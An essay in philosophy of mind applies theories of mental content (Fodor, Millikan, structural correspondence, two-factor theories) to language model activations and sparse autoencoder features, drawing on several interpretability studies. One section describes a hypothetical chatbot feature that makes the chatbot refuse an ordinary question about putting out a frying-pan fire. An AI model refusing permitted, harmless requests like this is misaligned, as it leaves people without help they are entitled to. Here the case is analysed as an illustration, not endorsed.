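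Cows also cause COW only by affecting the farmer's senses. Suppose they always did so through one pattern of light on the retina. If that pattern stopped causing COW, cows would stop causing it too. If cows changed colour, they might no longer cause COW, but the old pattern still would. By Fodor's test, COW would then mean the pattern. Fodor replied that cows don't cause COW through any single pattern, because a whiff or a glimpse can be enough for someone who knows about cows, and nobody could list all the ways it can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may leave no fundamental law. Cows would still cause COW if any one pattern stopped doing so, and each pattern could still cause COW if cows no longer produced it.

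Another objection is that Fodor can't explain the dependence in the obvious way, by saying that COW means *cow* and that the farmer took the horse for a cow. He wanted to derive meaning from the dependence, so using meaning to explain it would be circular. A defender might say instead that the farmer learned the symbol from cows, and that horses trigger it because they resemble cows. This avoids the circularity, but the theory then relies on a history of learning, as its teleological rivals do.

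Things that always go together are also a problem for the theory. Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. If jadeite had lost the power to cause their symbol for jade, nephrite would have lost it too, and vice versa. Because the dependence is mutual, the theory implies that the symbol means neither mineral, and for the same reason that it doesn't mean *jade*.

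Some of these pairs can't be separated even in principle. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan points out that whatever natural relation connects a mental state with cows also connects it with cow stages, which are brief temporal slices of cows. Quine offers another alternative, undetached cow parts. Nobody meets a cow without meeting undetached parts of it, so neither could lose its power to cause COW while the other kept it. The theory gives a different wrong result for *triangle* and *trilateral*. Every trilateral is a triangle, so the second condition, which concerns only things that aren't triangles, doesn't apply to trilaterals. Hidden unit H in the network that sorts figures could satisfy the conditions for both contents.

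In lectures published in 1994, Fodor used inference to answer Quine's example. A cow's ear is both an ear and an undetached cow part. If COW meant *undetached cow part*, the farmer should be willing to judge that the ear is a COW and an ear, but he isn't. This test requires knowing which of the farmer's symbols means *and*, which Fodor determined by the symbol's role in inference. So even Fodor relied on what a thinker does with symbols to exclude a content that causes couldn't exclude.

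### Cows or the word "cow"?

Suppose a language model is trained only on text, and one of its units, C, becomes active whenever the input contains the word "cow". Cows affect C only through what people write about them. If English speakers renamed the animal, the word "cow" would still activate C. But if the word stopped activating C, cows would no longer affect it. By Fodor's test, C therefore represents the word, not the animal.

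Fodor's reply about whiffs and glimpses might help if C responded to more than one word, for example if it also became active for "vache", "the animal that moos" and a description of a milking shed. No list of phrases would then cover everything that activates C. These texts are all about cows, which suggests that C tracks either cows or mentions of cows.

Mentions seem the better candidate. Williams (2025) observes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. People also think about absent cows, but seeing a real one reliably makes them think of cows. A cow can affect C only through text.

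Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a thought experiment in 2020. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics taps an undersea cable and listens to two stranded English speakers exchanging messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of them convincingly. Bender and Koller think that it still has no idea what a coconut is. Their argument is most persuasive if a state can be about something in the world only through causal links and correlations.

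### Maps made from text

A map of a town can be accurate even if the person who drew it had only read about the town. It represents the streets partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. This is a *structural correspondence*, a way of pairing internal states with things in the world that preserves relations. If f pairs each state with a thing, then for any states a and b,

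R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)),

where R is a relation between states and S a relation between things. R and S can be quite different relations. In a rat's hippocampus, certain cells are each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other. Excitation between cells thus corresponds to nearness between places.

Language models contain many such correspondences. In one study that Williams describes, the similarities between a model's activations for colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" modestly matched the similarities between the colours themselves. But this is weak evidence that the model represents colours, because correspondences are so easy to find. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids. The activations might also match the colours only because they match how people use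 colour words, if the words' statistics mirror the colours.

Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. Processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, but nothing in the brain responds to these differences, so they fail the first requirement. The asteroids fail the second because they don't affect whether the frog gets food.

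Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied models that, after an example about France, answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. They found that the models added a certain vector to the activations in some layers. When they added the same vector while a model was processing "China", the model tended to answer "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it worked, the model's answer depended on a relation between activations.

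The second requirement depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, but fails if its task is to state the truth. Williams holds that training determines the task and, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, concludes that fine-tuning on human ratings can give a model the task of answering correctly.

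A model whose task is prediction might still use a map of the facts, and Williams proposes an experiment to find out. Writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the pattern of which words appear together can differ from the pattern of which capitals belong to which countries. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment improves performance more. For a pre-trained model, better performance would mean giving higher probabilities to the words that people write.

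Yida Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two pre-trained models, then moved the activations away from the right coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country each city was in. Williams notes that the study scored answers by whether they were true rather than by how probable they were in text, and that it didn't test the rival pattern of words.

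In this account, the way a state is used determines which of its correspondences supplies its content. This is a good answer to the claim that a model with text-only input can't refer to the world. But for a model trained on human ratings, there is a third pattern the state could correspond to, which is what the raters believe. To distinguish the raters' beliefs from the facts, the experiment should include capitals that most raters get wrong.

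### What activates a feature and what it promotes

So far, causes and effects have each left several contents open. In language models, they can also point to different contents. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly in text about business competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. They interpret it as promoting the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A description based only on the feature's causes or only on its effects would leave out war or business, respectively.

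They compared ways of labelling thousands of features automatically. The usual way is to show a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. Their two alternatives base the label on the tokens the feature promotes, which are found either by calculating them from the model's weights or by amplifying the feature and seeing which logits change. To test a label against causes, they had a model write sentences that should and shouldn't activate the feature if the label is right. To test it against effects, they amplified each of three features separately and asked a judge which resulting set of text fitted the label.

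Labels based on causes generally did better on the first test, but those based on effects did better on the second. In the second test, for features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, the judge picked the right text for 49 per cent of the labels based on causes and 55 to 57 per cent of those based on effects. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

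Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, located this difference in the weights. A sparse autoencoder has an *encoder*, which computes how active each feature is, and a *decoder*, which turns the active features back into activations. Each feature i therefore has two vectors. The encoder vector eᵢ determines what activates it, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream. Liu and Deng compared each vector with the model's vocabulary:

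input score of token t = eᵢ · E(t)

output score of token t = Norm(dᵢ) · U(t)

E(t) is the vector with which the model first represents token t, U(t) is the vector it uses to compute t's logit, and Norm is the rescaling it applies just before computing the logits. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature tends to promote the token.

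They counted a feature as *semantic* on either side if its top tokens formed a coherent group, meaning that the top ten had fairly similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. They set the thresholds at the median for one layer and applied them to all the others.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, the share of features that were semantic by output scores rose steadily from almost zero in the earliest layers to over 50 per cent in the last. The share by input scores was very high at the start but negligible after the first third of the model. Features mostly recognise tokens in the early layers and predict them in the late ones. This pattern may depend on the model's design, since Llama has separate vectors for reading and predicting a token. Liu and Deng found that two Gemma-2 models, which use the same vectors for both, had a high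 share of semantic features at both ends and a lower share in the middle, by either score.

These trends show that a method using only a feature's causes or only its effects will find very little to label in some layers. Because the trends compare whole populations of features, they don't show that a typical feature has one content by its causes and another by its effects.

Liu and Deng then checked the output scores by removing features. In each of eight Llama layers, from 16 to 30, they took up to 100 semantic features and found a text that strongly activated each one. They set the feature to zero and measured how much the logit of its top-scoring token changed. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature of about the same size that was active at the same place in the text.

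| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Median change, semantic feature | Median change, comparison feature | Pairs where the semantic feature had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| 22 | 2.93 | 0.09 | 97% |
| 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

A change of 4.64 changes a token's odds relative to an unaffected token by a factor of about 100. The output scores therefore predict real effects. This is less surprising in the last layers, where few later computations can interfere. The experiment also tested only the decoder's side. Liu and Deng acknowledge that removing a feature can't show what activates it. They also removed no features from the early layers of Llama, where the input scores were most informative.

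A feature can have a precise output-side role without promoting any recognisable word. Liu and Deng also identified features that influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Removing one of these changed the relevant attention far more than removing a comparison feature did.

### Features with no single effect

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a feature has the same effect each time. Removing a feature always changes the activations in the same direction, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the logits. The team removed features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, in up to 64 contexts each, and compared the logit changes.

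Some of the features came from a task about which country a city is in. Hoang and colleagues call these *value-like*, because each should go with a stable piece of information. Of the 10,632 of these features with enough data, across three types of autoencoder, only 25 pushed the logits in one consistent direction. About a fifth had effects that varied in a fairly simple way, and most of the others showed no clear pattern.

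Other features were *pointer-like*. They were active in tasks where the right output changes from prompt to prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Of 239 selected features, only six had effects with a simple structure. But removing nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18 per cent, whereas removing nine similarly active features left it at about 94 per cent on average.

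If a feature's content were the word it promotes, a pointer-like feature would have a different content whenever it promoted a different word, or no content at all. An output-based theory does better to treat the operation as the content, for example *copy the word that came next*. The results come from one layer of one model, but they count against assuming that every feature with an important effect stands for a concept.

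A feature's effects can also suggest a content unrelated to what normally activates it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a tiny network that compressed 32 input variables into eight dimensions, so it was clear what each state should represent. The network stored some pairs of variables as opposite directions along one line. For one such pair, an autoencoder learned a single unit, which was active whenever variable 1 was present and never when variable 8 was. But forcing the unit to a negative value raised the network's output for variable 8 about 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

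The encoder can't produce negative values, so this effect occurs only when somebody intervenes. Someone who relied on steering alone might still say that the unit represents variable 8 when it is negative. The case is better evidence that not every steering effect can be trusted than that the unit's causes really conflict with its normal effects. Bal found two such inactive matches among 22 in a good autoencoder and three among 18 in a poor one. In GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, one of seven matched features was never active for its supposed concept.

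### A feature for danger

A hypothetical feature, D, is active when a user's question to a chatbot concerns something dangerous, and it makes the chatbot more likely to refuse. During training, most of the questions that activated D were requests for help in hurting people, and raters approved of the refusals. A user now asks how to put out a fire in a frying pan. D becomes active, and the chatbot refuses.

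| Basis of D's content | Content of D | Verdict on this occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | This question concerns danger | Accurate |
| Effects | Refuse | Bad instruction |
| Causes and effects, giving one content | This user wants help to do harm | Inaccurate |
| Causes and effects, giving two contents | This question concerns danger; refuse | Accurate description, bad instruction |

The third row applies Millikan's method to D. Refusing worked in training because the user usually wanted help to do harm, which explains the success better than danger in general does. The fourth row treats D as one of Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" states, which both describe and direct, as Mallory suggests word embeddings do. In that case the causes and effects don't compete, because the causes supply D's descriptive content and the effects supply its directive content.

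Not every state with an effect should count as directing something. The farmer's symbol COW may lead him to shut a gate, but only if he wants to keep the cows in. With another aim, it would lead him to open it. A bee's dance, by contrast, sends other bees to the nectar without needing a separate desire. So we should ask what else uses D. If its only important effect is refusal, the fourth row seems right. If D also helps the chatbot answer "Is this dangerous?" and decide when to add a warning, it looks more like a description that several later stages use, and the instruction to refuse belongs to one of those stages.

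Further training could show how the rows differ. Suppose that engineers leave the causes of D unchanged but train the chatbot to respond to D with safety advice. On the first row, D's content stays the same, and on the second it changes completely. On the fourth, the description stays the same but the instruction changes. The fourth answer seems the most natural, since it explains both why the same questions still activate D and why the chatbot now behaves differently.

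The third row is harder to apply after the change. Safety advice is useful whenever there is danger, whatever the user wants, so the content of D would gradually broaden as the new training replaced the old. Nobody could say exactly when it had broadened, but this kind of vagueness is familiar and not specific to D.

### What keeps two factors together?

In the 1980s, Ned Block and other philosophers defended *two-factor theories* of content. One factor is a state's role in reasoning and action. The other is what the state refers to, or when it is true, which depends on the state's relations to the world. The two factors are meant to be aspects of a single thought, unlike the description and instruction in D.

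The theories were designed for two kinds of case. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Thoughts about that liquid play the same role as our thoughts about water but refer to something else. Thoughts about the morning star and thoughts about the evening star, by contrast, play different roles but refer to the same planet. A theory with only one factor has trouble with one case or the other.

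Fodor and Lepore asked in *Holism* what keeps the two factors aligned. If they are independent, a thought could have the role of the thought that 4 is a prime number and the truth condition that water is wet. It is hard to say what someone with this thought would be thinking. A two-factor theorist could require the role to suit the truth condition. But a role suits a truth condition only if it is the role that a thought with that content ought to have, so the naturalist would be assuming the content she set out to explain.

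One response is to give up the division between the factors. Gilbert Harman defended a single role that extends into the world and so includes what people perceive and what they act on. This removes the gap, but defenders of the view still have to explain how perceiving cows and shutting gates combine to give a state one content.

The best reply explains the alignment between a state's causes and effects by learning or selection. If text about cows activated a state that made a language model write about prime numbers, that state would worsen the model's predictions whenever cows came up. Training would then weaken either the state's response to cows or its effect on the output. This explanation refers to activations, weights and losses, but not to content.

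This shows why mismatched states should be rare, but Fodor and Lepore asked why they couldn't exist. To answer that, the theorist has to make the link between a state's causes and effects part of the theory. She could say that a state has content only if learning or selection favoured its effects because of some condition in the world that its causes tracked, and that this condition is its content. A state that combined cows with prime numbers by accident would then have no content of this kind, rather than two conflicting contents.

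This answers the objection, but the two factors are no longer independent, and the theory has become a version of Millikan's or Shea's. It therefore has the same implications for Swampman as their theories do, and it also cannot distinguish *triangle* from *trilateral*.
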